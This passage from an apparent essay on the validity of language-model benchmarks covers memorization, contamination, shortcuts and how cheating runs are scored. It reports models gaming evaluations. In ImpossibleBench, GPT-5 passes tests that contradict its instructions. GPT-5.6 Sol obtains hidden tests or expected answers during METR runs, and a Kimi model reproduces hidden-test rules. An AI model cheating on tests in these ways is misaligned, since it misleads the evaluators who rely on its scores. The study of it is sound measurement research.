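This is weak evidence about whether GPT-4 has a personality. It concerns one item, and the analysis had to leave out 18 of the questionnaire's 60 items because GPT-4's answers to them never varied. The comparison also mixes the two levels, since the human loading describes differences between 470 people and GPT-4's describes differences between 100 runs of one model. The argument about Einstein gives no reason to expect these to match, even if GPT-4 were open-minded in exactly the human sense. One person who answered 100 times without remembering her earlier answers might also produce a loading far from .60. Sühr and colleagues accept that treating a model as a population is disputable, and say they followed earlier researchers in doing so. Their result is a good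 reason to distrust studies that treat many runs of a model as if they were many people.

They have a stronger argument against studies that only compare averages. Personality questionnaires usually reverse the scoring of some items, so that agreeing with "I am quiet" lowers the score for extraversion. If half the items on a five-point scale are reversed, a model that always chooses option 4 gets an average of 3. Human averages in one reference sample ranged from 2.89 to 3.66. A model could therefore match the typical person without responding to the content of the items.

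Invariance can also fail between language models. MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions on many subjects, has 1,763 questions on law and 303 on chemistry, so an improvement of ten percentage points adds about 176 right answers in law but about 30 in chemistry. Training a model on legal questions will raise its total, but Sühr and colleagues think it absurd to say that this makes the model more generally intelligent. If the subjects are connected only because someone has added up their scores, the total resembles an index of socioeconomic status, and each subject's weight depends on how many questions the benchmark's makers happened to collect.

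### Ability or size?

Larger language models generally score higher on most benchmarks, so a latent variable that researchers take for an ability may only reflect the models' size. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) examined this using the scores of 4,395 models on 19 tasks, such as detecting sarcasm and keeping track of objects as people swap them. An ordinary reflective model produced one dominant latent variable, which explained 72% of the variation the tasks shared. Size, measured by the logarithm of the number of adjustable parameters, accounted for 47% of the variation in this latent variable. Kearns concluded that the latent variable was a proxy for size, and he thinks the "artificial general ability" that earlier researchers had reported was one too.

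In his alternative, size affects abilities and abilities affect scores. For model *j* it amounts to

$$f_j = w\log n_j + u_j, \qquad b_j = L f_j + e_j$$

where *n<sub>j</sub>* is the number of parameters, *f<sub>j</sub>* is a list of abilities, and *b<sub>j</sub>* is the list of task scores after a transformation that allows for guessing and for the limits of 0 and 100%. The errors *u<sub>j</sub>* and *e<sub>j</sub>* let models of the same size differ in ability, and models of the same ability differ in their scores. With this model, Kearns found three main latent variables, which explained 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variation. The smallest of them mattered most for tasks that require many steps, such as tracking the swapped objects.

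He says that including size exposed the dominant variable as an illusion, but transforming the scores seems to have been enough to break it up. When he transformed the scores and left size out, he got almost the same three variables, with shares of 41%, 37% and 14%.

A correlation with model size also doesn't show that a latent variable is merely a proxy for size. Older children are better at arithmetic, but arithmetic ability isn't age. If larger models have more ability, and get more answers right because of it, then ability will correlate with size and still be a real cause of the scores.

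Kearns also used his ability estimates to predict scores on tasks he had held back. The average squared error was 1.16, compared with 1.47 for a rival method, but the difference was not statistically significant. He calls his model "purely observational" and says it gives him no rigorous basis for claiming that capabilities cause the scores. Many of the models on the leaderboard he used are also adaptations of a few originals, as Sühr and colleagues point out, so 4,395 models provide much less independent evidence than 4,395 people would. And even if the three latent variables correspond to real differences between models, they don't show how any one model keeps track of the objects.

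### Who took the test?

Researchers don't agree on who or what the test-taker is when they test a language model, a question that doesn't arise when a child takes an arithmetic test. Sühr and colleagues note that some researchers treat a model as an individual, others treat it as a population, and some instruct one model to play many characters and treat each character as a respondent.

The software around a model raises the same question. Suppose a test-taker must work out the rules of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, and a model scores 60% with the standard harness that the testers use for every model but 95% with another. A harness is a program that shows the model each situation, carries out its moves and controls how much of the earlier play it can consult. The two harnesses manage the record of earlier play differently.

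If the test-taker is the model, the harness is a test condition, like a rule about whether children may use scrap paper. The 35-point gap then doesn't reflect any difference in ability, and a fair comparison between models needs the same harness for all of them. On this view, 60% is the figure to compare with other models' scores. But even a common harness may suit some models better than others. Equally able models would then get different scores, and measurement invariance would fail.

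If the test-taker is the model together with its harness, two test-takers took the test, and both scores may be accurate. A company that plans to buy the combined system has good reason to prefer this description. A researcher who wants to know whether the model itself is better than a rival at working out rules can't use the higher score until she knows how much of it comes from the harness.

Unlike a leaderboard, two such scores would also come close to an experiment on a single model, since the model stayed the same while the software around it changed. If nothing else differed, the change of harness caused the rise in the score. It would remain unclear whether the new harness let the model use an ability it already had or did part of the work for it.

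## What does a score measure when the answers were memorized?

A model may also get an answer right because the question and its answer were in its training data, much like the child who saw the arithmetic test the day before. Contamination is the presence of test items, or close copies of them, in a model's training data. Memorization is answering an item by recalling that item or its answer from training. Contamination makes memorization possible, but a model can train on an item and still get it wrong.

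### How test items get into training data

Developers train language models on text from all over the web, which may include a benchmark's own files. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) lists other ways test material can enter training data. Blog posts and teaching materials discuss the questions and their solutions. Developers also fine-tune models, or train them further, on smaller sets of examples, some of which closely resemble benchmark items. A few developers add test items on purpose to raise their scores. Benchmark makers increase the risk when they reuse old material. Bean and colleagues found that 38.2% of the benchmarks in their review took data from earlier benchmarks or human exams.

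In *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025), researchers deliberately contaminated a small model by fine-tuning it on 10,000 ordinary examples plus three copies each of six whole benchmarks. It averaged 53.27% on those benchmarks, compared with 42.47% for a version trained on 15,000 ordinary examples. Contamination raised the average by nearly 11 points, but the model still got almost half the questions wrong, even though each had appeared three times in its training data. A version trained on 1.2 million ordinary examples, with no copies of the benchmarks, averaged 61.18%.

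Recalling an item also differs from having learned a method from similar items. A child who practises 7 × 8 and 6 × 9 may learn to multiply, and can then work out 12 × 13. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) studies "semantic duplicates", which are training examples that look different from a test item but pose the same problem, so that learning to solve one is enough to solve the other. For example, one test item asks for a function that flattens a nested list, and the training data contained another programmer's function for the same job.

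Spiesberger and colleagues searched the published training data of the model Olmo 3 and found at least one semantic duplicate for every problem in MBPP, a benchmark of short programming tasks. Developers usually look for contamination by searching for matching strings of text. No single method the researchers tried removed more than 6.5% of the duplicates.

They then fine-tuned Olmo 3 on half the items of a benchmark and tested it on both halves. When they trained it on exact copies of MBPP problems, accuracy rose by 17 points on those problems and by 9 points on the other half. Recall may explain the difference between the two gains, but not the 9-point gain on problems the model hadn't seen. On MuSR, a benchmark of reasoning about short stories, accuracy rose by about 20 points on both halves, so recall of particular items seems to have contributed little.

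The gains mostly didn't extend to related benchmarks, so Spiesberger and colleagues call them shallow. For MuSR this is weak evidence, because the model scored close to chance on the related benchmark to begin with. *On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning* (2024) had earlier found that models learned to reason about logic puzzles as they memorized more of them. Finding test items in the training data therefore doesn't show that the model learned only the answers.

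### A model that remembers half the test

A simple model, which is only an illustration, shows what memorization does to a score. Suppose a language model has memorized a share *m* of the items and always gets these right. It solves a share *a* of the rest, and would have solved the same share of the memorized items if it had never seen them. Its score is

$$S = m + (1-m)\,a$$

Let *a* be the share of unmemorized questions a model answers correctly. A model with *a* = 0.60 that has memorized nothing scores 0.60. A model with *a* = 0.40 that has memorized half the test scores 0.50 + 0.50 × 0.40 = 0.70, so the weaker solver ranks higher.

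We might expect the causal theory to reject such a test, but it doesn't have to. If someone raised the second model's ability from 0.40 to 0.60 and left its memory alone, its score would rise from 0.70 to 0.80. In general, a small improvement in *a* raises the score by 1 − *m* times as much:

$$\frac{\partial S}{\partial a} = 1-m$$

As long as *m* is below 1, differences in ability still cause differences in scores, so the test is valid for problem-solving ability by the causal definition. It is also badly biased, but Borsboom treats bias as a separate fault. The test is invalid by this definition only if ability makes no difference to scores. This happens when every model under comparison has memorized every item, because they all score 1 regardless of ability.

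The latent variable account that Borsboom and colleagues considered in 2003 is stricter, because it requires scores to depend only on the attribute. Two models with equal ability but different amounts of memorization would get different scores, so the test would not meet this requirement.

Messick would count the effect of memorization on scores as construct-irrelevant variance and would judge the test less valid as that effect grew. He would treat the reading test that rewarded test-wiseness the same way.

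The causal theorist could again report how much of the variation in scores the attribute causes. Suppose ability averages 0.50 across a group of models, with a standard deviation of 0.10, and the memorized share averages 0.30, with a standard deviation of 0.20. If the two are independent, ability alone accounts for about 32% of the variance in scores and memorization alone for about 65%. The rest comes from the two in combination.

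But this measure can miss contamination entirely. If every model has memorized exactly 30% of the test, differences in ability cause all the variation in scores, but a model that solves half of unfamiliar problems scores 0.65 instead of 0.5. The share of variance shows how far we can trust a ranking, and we need a separate estimate of bias before we can trust the score. The yes-or-no definition therefore needs more than one number to supplement it, which fits Borsboom's view that the merits of tests don't fall on a single scale.

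### What fresh items reveal

To separate ability from memory, a tester can write new items that the model can't have seen. If they are exactly as hard as the old ones, the model scores *a* on them, and its score drops by

$$S-a = m\,(1-a)$$

The weaker solver's score drops by 0.50 × 0.60 = 0.30, from 0.70 to 0.40. The stronger solver stays at 0.60 and regains first place. The tester can also calculate the memorized share by dividing the drop by 1 − *a*.

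The size of the drop depends on ability as well as memorization. If a model solves 95% of unfamiliar problems and has memorized half the test, its score drops by only 2.5 percentage points. A small drop in a very strong model is poor evidence that it memorized little, although it shows that memorization hardly affected its score.

In 2024, Hugh Zhang and colleagues tested models on GSM1k, a set of newly written problems in the style of GSM8K, and looked for models that did worse on the new problems than on the old ones.

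A small experiment in *CoEval* (2026) shows why fresh questions are useful and why their results can be inconclusive. Researchers trained a very small model to memorize 200 public science questions. It scored 1.00 on them, while GPT-4o mini, a much more capable model, scored 0.845. On 100 fresh questions, GPT-4o mini scored 0.81 and the small model scored 0.74, but chance might explain that seven-question gap.

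The memorizer's drop of 0.26 also overstates the effect of memorization. Before this training, the same small model scored 0.625 on the public questions and 0.53 on the fresh ones, so the fresh questions were probably harder. The researchers subtract this difference and attribute the remaining 0.16 to memorization. The training also raised the model's score on fresh questions from 0.53 to 0.74, so the model had learned something besides the 200 answers.

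Comparing scores on original test items and paraphrases can greatly overstate memorization if the paraphrases are harder. Xiao and Cheng (2026) made this comparison in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*. On HellaSwag, a benchmark of choosing the most sensible ending for a passage, models that had not trained on the test scored about 21 points lower on the paraphrases. A tester who attributed the whole drop to memorization would have wrongly concluded that all of these models had trained on the test.

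The formula also assumes that models memorize easy and hard items equally often. Spiesberger and colleagues found that easier programming problems were more likely to have semantic duplicates in the training data. If a model has mainly memorized items it could have solved anyway, its score will drop by less than *m*(1 − *a*) on fresh items. New items may also not stay fresh for long, or may not be fresh at all. *Uncheatable Eval* (2026) warns that a recent publication date doesn't prove a test set is clean, since its contents may overlap with older text.

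### Do rankings survive?

If all models have memorized the same share of a test, those with a higher *a* still score higher, though the gaps between scores are multiplied by 1 − *m*. Contamination changes a ranking only when models have memorized different shares, as the two models above had.

Xiao and Cheng treat memorization as a question of measurement invariance, because a contaminated item is easier for a model that memorized it than for an equally able model that didn't. Using existing answers from 47 public models on four benchmarks, including GSM8K and MMLU, they ranked the models once by the original items and once by paraphrases of them. The two rankings correlated at 0.997, where 1 would mean an identical order, and no model moved more than three places.

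Xiao and Cheng also applied their method to models that other researchers had fine-tuned in known ways, to check that it could detect contamination. Models trained on the test items gained on average 0.187 more on the original wording than on the paraphrases, after a correction for difficulty. Models trained only on the benchmark's legitimate practice questions showed no such advantage. When Xiao and Cheng ranked one heavily contaminated model among the public ones, it fell 17 places on GSM8K after they switched to paraphrases.

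This is good evidence about the rankings of those 47 models, all from 2024 or earlier, but weaker evidence about contamination in general. The method can't detect memorization that helps every model equally, so for the public models it doesn't establish the first half of the paper's title, that contamination inflates scores. It also missed models that had trained on the paraphrases themselves, which only a comparison with newly generated questions revealed. A developer could exploit this weakness to hide contamination.

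Newer models may differ more in how much they have memorized. In *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026) examined four base models, which have had only the first, general stage of training. They gave each model a few solved examples and one test question, then let it keep writing after it had answered. Some models wrote out further questions from the same test, in order and with the correct answers, although none of these were in the prompt.

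Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96.3% of the problems in the programming benchmark HumanEval, together with their reference solutions, and copied a misspelling of "example". It also reproduced 80.1% of GSM8K. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9.1% of HumanEval and 0.8% of GSM8K. A model probably could not write out a long question word for word, including a spelling mistake, without having trained on it.

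The effect on the scores is much less clear. Qin and colleagues recalculated each model's average over 20 benchmarks, counting every reproduced item as wrong. ERNIE's average fell from 85.17 to 68.55, and its rank fell from first to last. In the terms of the illustration, they replaced *m* + (1 − *m*)*a* with (1 − *m*)*a*, which assumes that the model would have failed every item it had memorized. This method would give the weaker solver 0.20, although it scores 0.40 on fresh items.

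In their GSM8K results, the adjustment lowered ERNIE's score by 74 points, from 91.21% to 17.21%. But ERNIE could earn credit on only 19.9% of the items, and it got about 86% of those right. It got about 92% of the reproduced items right, which is only six points higher. On HumanEval, it solved all of the few problems it hadn't reproduced. The 86% isn't a clean measure of ability, because the researchers' test can miss memorized material and ERNIE may have memorized some of the remaining items too. Still, its fall to last place depends on an assumption that its answers to those items give us reason to doubt.

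### The audit of SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real programming problems from 12 open-source projects. The model gets a description of a fault and the unrepaired code, and its repair has to pass tests that it can't see. Developers routinely reported scores on it when they released new models. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) explained why the company had stopped doing so.

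OpenAI first looked at 138 problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them. In one case, the tests require a function named `get_annotation`, a name that doesn't appear in the description, so a correct fix that uses another name fails.

On an item with a flaw like this, *a* is close to zero for everyone, however good they are at programming, but a model that remembers the original repair can pass. About 82 items, or 16% of the benchmark, are flawed. If nobody could pass them without memory, a perfect programmer relying on skill alone would score about 84%. The best reported score at the time was 80.9%, so there was little room for better programming to raise it.

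OpenAI also used GPT-5 to question GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash, with up to 15 turns per problem to draw out details that should not have been available to them. All three reproduced the original repair, or exact wording from the description, for at least some problems. Gemini did this for one problem when given little more than the problem's identification number.

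These examples show that the models had trained on some of the material, but OpenAI doesn't report how many of the 500 problems each had memorized, so we can't calculate how much memory added to any score. The rise from 74.9% to 80.9% over the previous six months might have come from memory, better programming or both. OpenAI's conclusion that improvements on the benchmark no longer reflect real improvements is plausible for scores near the ceiling, but it goes further than the published evidence.

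It can also be hard to decide what counts as memorization. In another flawed problem, this one from Django, the tests require a parameter called `edit_only`. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that a later version of Django had introduced it. A programmer who knew Django's release notes well might have guessed the same thing, and we would probably credit her with expertise. *Schrödinger's Code Repository* (2026) describes a method for drawing finer distinctions, in which experts reveal the problem description piece by piece, without showing the code, and record whether the model can already identify the files involved, the idea behind the repair or the lines of the patch.

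OpenAI recommended a replacement, SWE-bench Pro, on which the models had shown much less sign of memorization. OpenAI later audited SWE-bench Pro and estimated that about 30% of its tasks were broken.

A conflict item gives stronger evidence about how a model reached its answer. Qin and colleagues recount a test in which Joachim Schaeffer and Tilman Räuker studied a Kimi model on Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of practical computer tasks with hidden tests. The model sometimes stated rules that appeared only in those tests. Schaeffer and Räuker then edited some instructions to contradict the rules, and the model kept applying the old rules, whereas a model that was following its instructions would have changed its answer.

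When Qin and colleagues looked for the same behaviour, Kimi K3.1 Pro stated what seemed to be hidden rules on 9 of 63 tasks, and the earlier Kimi K3 did so on 1. An automatic judge made these counts, and some of the rules may be easy to guess. For example, one task asked for a harmony in the style of Bach, and the model gave the four vocal ranges that the tests check, but a trained musician might have assumed the same ranges.

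### When recall is the intended process

A test of factual knowledge may ask for the capital of Australia. Nobody can work out "Canberra" by reasoning, so recall is the intended response process. A model acquires the attribute being measured, factual knowledge, by training on text that contains the answer.

Contamination can mislead even here. A test of capitals usually uses about twenty questions to measure knowledge of nearly two hundred. A child who has learned only those twenty answers knows twenty facts, but her full marks greatly overstate her knowledge of capitals. If *a* is the share of capitals that she knows apart from the test, the formula for the drop applies as before, and a tester can measure the drop by asking about other countries. A model may also have memorized that the answer to question 14 is option C without connecting Australia with Canberra, which a tester could detect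 by shuffling the options.

Memorization can replace the process a personality questionnaire was designed for, even though the questionnaire has no right answers to memorize. Lin (2027) points out in *From Prompts to Constructs* that the items of a standard questionnaire may appear word for word on the web. A model's replies may then reflect memorized associations, even if they look like the replies of someone with a particular trait.

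Many benchmarks require both knowledge and reasoning. *MemoReason* (2026) separates them by asking the same reasoning questions about real and invented entities. Models did significantly worse with the invented ones, for which they had no facts to recall. But direct recall of facts was not the main cause of the drop in recent models, so a lower score on altered items doesn't by itself show that a model had been recalling the answers. Bean and colleagues recommend testing the required knowledge separately, so that a model doesn't lose marks for reasoning because it lacks a fact. They also suggest that benchmark makers can clarify a disputed term by stating what it excludes, for example that repeating a memorized answer isn't reasoning.

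## What does a score measure when a shortcut gives the right answer?

A test-taker who has never seen an item and can't solve it may still get it right by using a shortcut, a rule that gives right answers on a test through features unrelated to the intended attribute. Applicants who chose the longest answer on the insurance company's reading test were using one.

### Clever Hans

The best-known example of a shortcut comes from a horse called Hans, which answered arithmetic questions by tapping a hoof. Wilhelm von Osten, a teacher, showed Hans to visitors in Berlin in 1904 and believed he had taught the horse to think.

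In *Clever Hans*, the psychologist Oskar Pfungst describes how he tested whether the horse needed a questioner who knew the answer. Von Osten whispered one number in Hans's ear, Pfungst whispered another, and they asked for the total, which neither man knew. Hans was right 3 times out of 31. When they repeated the tests knowing both numbers, Hans was right 29 times. With numerals on cards, he was right 98% of the time if the questioner knew the number and 8% if nobody did. When Pfungst fitted him with large blinders, Hans got 89% right if he could still see the questioner and 6% if he couldn't.

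People who questioned Hans bent forward slightly to watch his hoof and, without realizing it, jerked their heads up a little when he reached the right number. Hans started tapping when they bent and stopped at the jerk. Pfungst confirmed this by making the movements on purpose. He asked Hans to add 3 and 4 but stayed bent until the fourteenth tap, and Hans tapped 14. Like the conflict items for the balance scale, this question separates two processes, because arithmetic gives 7 and following the cue gives 14.

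On the causal theory, von Osten's demonstrations weren't a valid test of Hans's arithmetic, because the horse couldn't count and so had no arithmetic ability to affect his taps. The questioner's arithmetic affected them instead. The results also depended on how well Hans could see the questioner's small movements. In one experiment, he answered accurately when the questioner stood up to three and a half metres away, and never correctly beyond four and a half. Von Osten asked most of the questions in that experiment and thought it tested the horse's hearing.

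### How a shortcut differs from memorization

Hans could answer a sum that was new to him, provided the questioner knew the total, so he hadn't memorized the answers. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) also distinguishes memorizing from using a shortcut in neural networks, which include language models. A network that has only memorized its training examples does badly on new examples of the same kind, while one that uses a shortcut does well on them. The shortcut fails only when the examples change so that the feature the network relies on no longer goes with the right answer.

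Geirhos and colleagues trained a network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and the moons in the other two corners. The network did well on new pictures with this layout but did no better than guessing when the layout changed, because it had learned to classify the shapes by position rather than appearance. The researchers also describe a program that seemed to detect pneumonia in X-ray scans. It had learned to recognize the hospital, for example by a metal marker on the scan, and to rely on how common pneumonia was there. It did poorly on scans from new hospitals.

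Suppose a test has two choices per item, and the longer choice is right on 80% of the items. Three test-takers, a solver, a memorizer and a cue-follower, each score 80%. The solver works out 60% of the items and guesses the rest, which gives 0.60 + 0.40 × 0.50 = 0.80. The memorizer remembers the answers to 60% of the items and also guesses the rest. The cue-follower always picks the longer choice.

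A tester now writes three more sets of equally difficult items. The fresh set has the same cue as the original. In the balanced set, the longer choice is right half the time, and in the conflict set it is always wrong.

| Test-taker | Original | Fresh | Balanced | Conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solver | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Memorizer | 80% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Cue-follower | 80% | 80% | 50% | 0% |

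Fresh items reveal the memorizer, but no number of them can distinguish the cue-follower from the solver. Only the balanced and conflict sets do that. The conflict set also shows that the cue-follower isn't just guessing, since the chance of getting 20 such items all wrong by guessing is less than one in a million.

A tester can balance only the cues she suspects, and a set balanced for length may still contain another cue. If she suspects length, she can also split the original items by whether the longer choice is correct. A model that always picks the longer choice scores 80% overall, but it gets every item right in the first group and every item wrong in the second. Unlike the specially written sets, though, these two groups may differ in difficulty.

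### Is the cue available, and does the model use it?

Pacchiardi, Cheke and colleagues (2024), in *Leaving the Barn Door Open for Clever Hans*, divided items in this way. They took 19 multiple-choice benchmarks, on subjects from legal reasoning to metaphor, and trained simple statistical classifiers to predict the right answers from features of the text. Most features were single words and pairs of neighbouring words, and others measured the text's readability. These classifiers can't reason about law or understand a metaphor, so if they predict the answers to items they weren't trained on, the benchmark contains cues that a test-taker could use instead of the intended ability.

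They measured the predictions with a statistic called Cohen's kappa,

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o-P_e}{1-P_e}$$

where *P<sub>o</sub>* is the share of right predictions and *P<sub>e</sub>* is the share that chance would give. The cue-follower in the example would have a kappa of (0.8 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.6 if both answers were equally common. Kappa was above 0.2 on 9 of the 19 benchmarks. On two of them, about corporate lobbying and spatial relations, it was above 0.6.

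To test whether language models used these cues, Pacchiardi and colleagues compared the accuracy of 44 models on the items that the classifiers had predicted correctly and on the rest. Models from OpenAI, Meta, Mistral AI and Writer tended to do better on the predictable items. Corrected for the number of comparisons, the p-values for these four companies were between 0.059 and 0.089, just above the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance. The models may also have done better because the predictable items were easier. The researchers rightly call their evidence inconclusive. They showed that a test-taker could do fairly well on several benchmarks of the time without the intended ability, but not that any language model had done so.

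Researchers can also look for available cues by hiding the question. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) reports that a model scored 51% on MMMU-Pro, a benchmark of questions about images, without seeing the image or the question. Guessing among the ten choices would give 10%. The paper notes that a model that can use such cues doesn't necessarily do so when it sees the whole item.

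A model that answers correctly without seeing the question isn't always taking a shortcut, either. *BenchMarker* (2026) gives the example of an item whose choices are Styrofoam plates, motor oil, medicine and a soda can. A model could pick the can because it is the only drink. But it could also work out that the question is probably about recycling, which would take some of the knowledge the item was meant to test. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (2025), which compared 12 models with and without the questions, also argues that such success isn't always a flaw.

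To separate the two cases, *BenchMarker* has models answer from the choices alone and then guess the missing question, and another model judges whether the guess is right. This evidence is useful but indirect, because a model that guesses the question after choosing an answer may not have chosen the answer by inferring the question.

The best way to show that a model uses a cue is to change only that cue in the item. Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Stress Testing Generalization*, did this with answer length in the multi-subject benchmark MMLU. They used GPT-4o to pad answers with unhelpful information, for example by attaching a remark about art and food to "Paris". They checked 100 of the rewritten items by hand and found a problem with one.

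| Model | Original | Right answer padded | One wrong answer padded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 60.3% | 89.0% | 36.3% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 85.4% | 94.1% | 75.6% |
| GPT-4o | 85.2% | 89.7% | 83.3% |

The padding clearly affected which answers the models chose, and it affected the smallest model most. But the experiment doesn't show how much length contributed to the original scores. A preference for long answers could only have raised those scores if the longer answers in MMLU were right more often than chance. Otherwise, this bias wouldn't have raised scores and may have lowered them. Zhao and colleagues also left out models that reason step by step before answering, so their figures may not apply to more recent systems.

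Altered items may also simply be harder, as the paraphrases of HellaSwag were. *None of the Above, Less of the Right* (2025) found that 28 language models did worse when "none of the above" was the right answer. In an earlier study that the paper cites, students' average score also fell on such questions, from 0.614 to 0.418. Perhaps some students had been relying on clues in the choices, but it may just be harder to reject every answer than to recognize a correct one.

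Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) avoided this problem in *ImpossibleBench* by writing conflict items for programming. They changed the automatic tests in existing problems to contradict the written instructions, and told the models to follow the instructions. A program that follows the instructions will fail the altered tests, so any program that passes must have used a shortcut. GPT-5 passed 76% of one set based on faults in real software projects, and 2.9% of another based on short, self-contained problems.

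On a third set of problems, stricter prompt wording reduced the rate at which GPT-5 used shortcuts from 92% to 1%, but changes in wording made no statistically significant difference to scores on the original problems. Either GPT-5 had rarely used shortcuts on the original problems, or it could solve most of them without shortcuts. Zhong and colleagues therefore showed that models used shortcuts on problems with no honest way to pass, but not that shortcuts had inflated scores on the original problems.

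### What the causal theory says about cue-followers

Return to the test where the longer choice is right on 80% of the items. Suppose a model follows this cue on a share *s* of the items, chosen regardless of difficulty, and answers the rest by the intended method with accuracy *a*. Its score is

$$S = 0.8\,s + (1-s)\,a$$

A model that only follows the cue has *s* = 1 and scores 0.80 whatever its ability. If every model being compared does this, differences in ability don't affect the scores, so the test is not a valid measure of that ability among these models.

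If one model follows the cue and the others solve the items, the test is still valid for the group, because ability affects the solvers' scores. But we can't infer anything about the cue-follower's ability from its own score of 80%. It may even be able to solve the items but use the cue instead. Borsboom's definition only concerns what makes test-takers differ, so it doesn't capture what is wrong with this one score, although a buyer of the model would want to know about it.

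The test is still valid for ability when a model mixes cue and method, as it was for the model that had memorized half the items, because an improvement in *a* still raises the score. Unlike memorizing right answers, though, following a cue can lower a score. A model with *a* = 0.95 would score 0.95 by the method alone and 0.875 if it followed the cue half the time. Following the cue moves scores toward the cue's accuracy of 80%, which raises the scores of weak models, lowers those of strong ones, and brings them closer together.

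Many models may use a cue only when they can't solve an item. A model that does this and solves a share *k* of the items scores *k* + 0.8(1 − *k*), so an improvement in *k* from 0.50 to 0.60 raises the score only from 0.90 to 0.92. This test is also valid by the causal definition, but it is too insensitive to be much use for comparing models.

Now take three models that all have *a* = 0.60 and differ only in how often they follow the cue.

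| Share of items on which the model follows the cue | Original score | Score on conflict items |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 60% |
| Half | 70% | 30% |
| All | 80% | 0% |

Ability explains none of this ranking, and the ranking reverses on conflict items, where the shortcut gives the wrong answer. The causal theorist can still call the test valid, for the same reason that a metre stick is still valid when the rods it measures are all the same length. The theorist would describe the fault as bias.

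Qwen2.5 72B and GPT-4o scored almost the same on the original MMLU items. Qwen led by 4.4 percentage points when the right answer was padded and trailed by 7.7 when a wrong one was. We don't know whether the two models were equally able, but which one scored higher depended on which answers were long.

### Three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026, METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models, published three very different results from the same runs of OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol. METR was trying to measure the model's time horizon, which *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced as a measure of ability. A model with a time horizon of two hours should succeed half the time on tasks that take a human expert two hours, though the model may finish them much faster.

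METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how the organization calculates the figure. It first estimates how long each task takes a human expert, usually by paying experts to attempt it. Then it fits a curve to the model's successes and failures, which one can write as

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}}$$

where *t* is the human time for the task, β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and *h* is the time horizon. When *t* equals *h*, the probability is one half. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged the collection to 228 tasks, but only 31 of them take people eight hours or more, so a few long tasks can strongly affect the result for a very capable model.

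METR counts a run as cheating if the model does better by exploiting faults in the test environment or by using a strategy that the task forbids. In some runs, GPT-5.6 Sol obtained information about the hidden tests or the expected answer. METR detected more cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. Exploiting a fault is a shortcut rather than memorization, since it also works on new tasks with the same fault.

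| How METR treated runs with cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its usual rule | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Not reported |

The highest value is about 24 times the lowest. In January, METR (2026) estimated that a time horizon is usually uncertain by about a factor of two in each direction. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*, 11.3 hours puts the model roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, while the highest value would put it far ahead. METR doesn't regard any of the three values as a robust measurement, and it considers its tasks unreliable for measuring horizons above 16 hours.

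Suppose a model attempts 20 long tasks, solves 6 honestly, fails 4 and cheats on 10. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 80% if it counts as success, and 60% if the tester leaves those runs out. We want to know what share of the tasks the model would have solved without cheating. If the tester has identified every case of cheating correctly, the answer lies between 30% and 80%. It is 60% only if the model would have done as well on those 10 tasks as on the others, which is unlikely if it cheats mostly when it is stuck. In METR's case, leaving out the cheating runs also removed all the data for several informative long tasks.

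If cheating counts as success, the time horizon reflects the ability to get a task marked as passed by any means. If it counts as failure, the horizon reflects both software ability and a tendency to follow the rules, because a model loses credit for cheating on a task it could have solved. Under either rule, two equally skilled models would get different horizons if one cheated more, so measurement invariance would fail.

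The causal theory doesn't determine which of the three values is right. Software ability probably affects all of them, since it helps a model solve tasks honestly and may also help it find faults to exploit. Each scoring rule could therefore give a valid test of software ability under the causal definition. But the model's ability was the same in all three calculations, so it can't explain why the results differ. They differ because of METR's choice of rule and because of how often, and on which tasks, the model cheated.

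METR concluded from the long-term trend and other benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI that GPT-5.6 Sol was probably not far ahead of other leading models. (OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, but METR says this didn't change its conclusions.) This is the kind of evidence that Cronbach and Meehl drew from a nomological network. It gives a reason to doubt the 270-hour figure, but it can't show which tasks the model would have solved honestly. To learn that, METR would have to repair the faults and rerun the tasks, or find instructions that stop the model from cheating. METR believes the wording of prompts and tasks can affect how often models cheat, as Zhong and colleagues found with GPT-5.

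## Can a capability defined only by results satisfy the theory?

We treat memorization and shortcuts as faults in a score because we assume that an ability is more than giving right answers. This assumption is natural for mathematical reasoning, but less so for a simple task such as adding two-digit numbers. If a machine gives the right sum for every pair of numbers from 10 to 99, many people would say that it can add them, however it gets the answers.

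### Three machines that add

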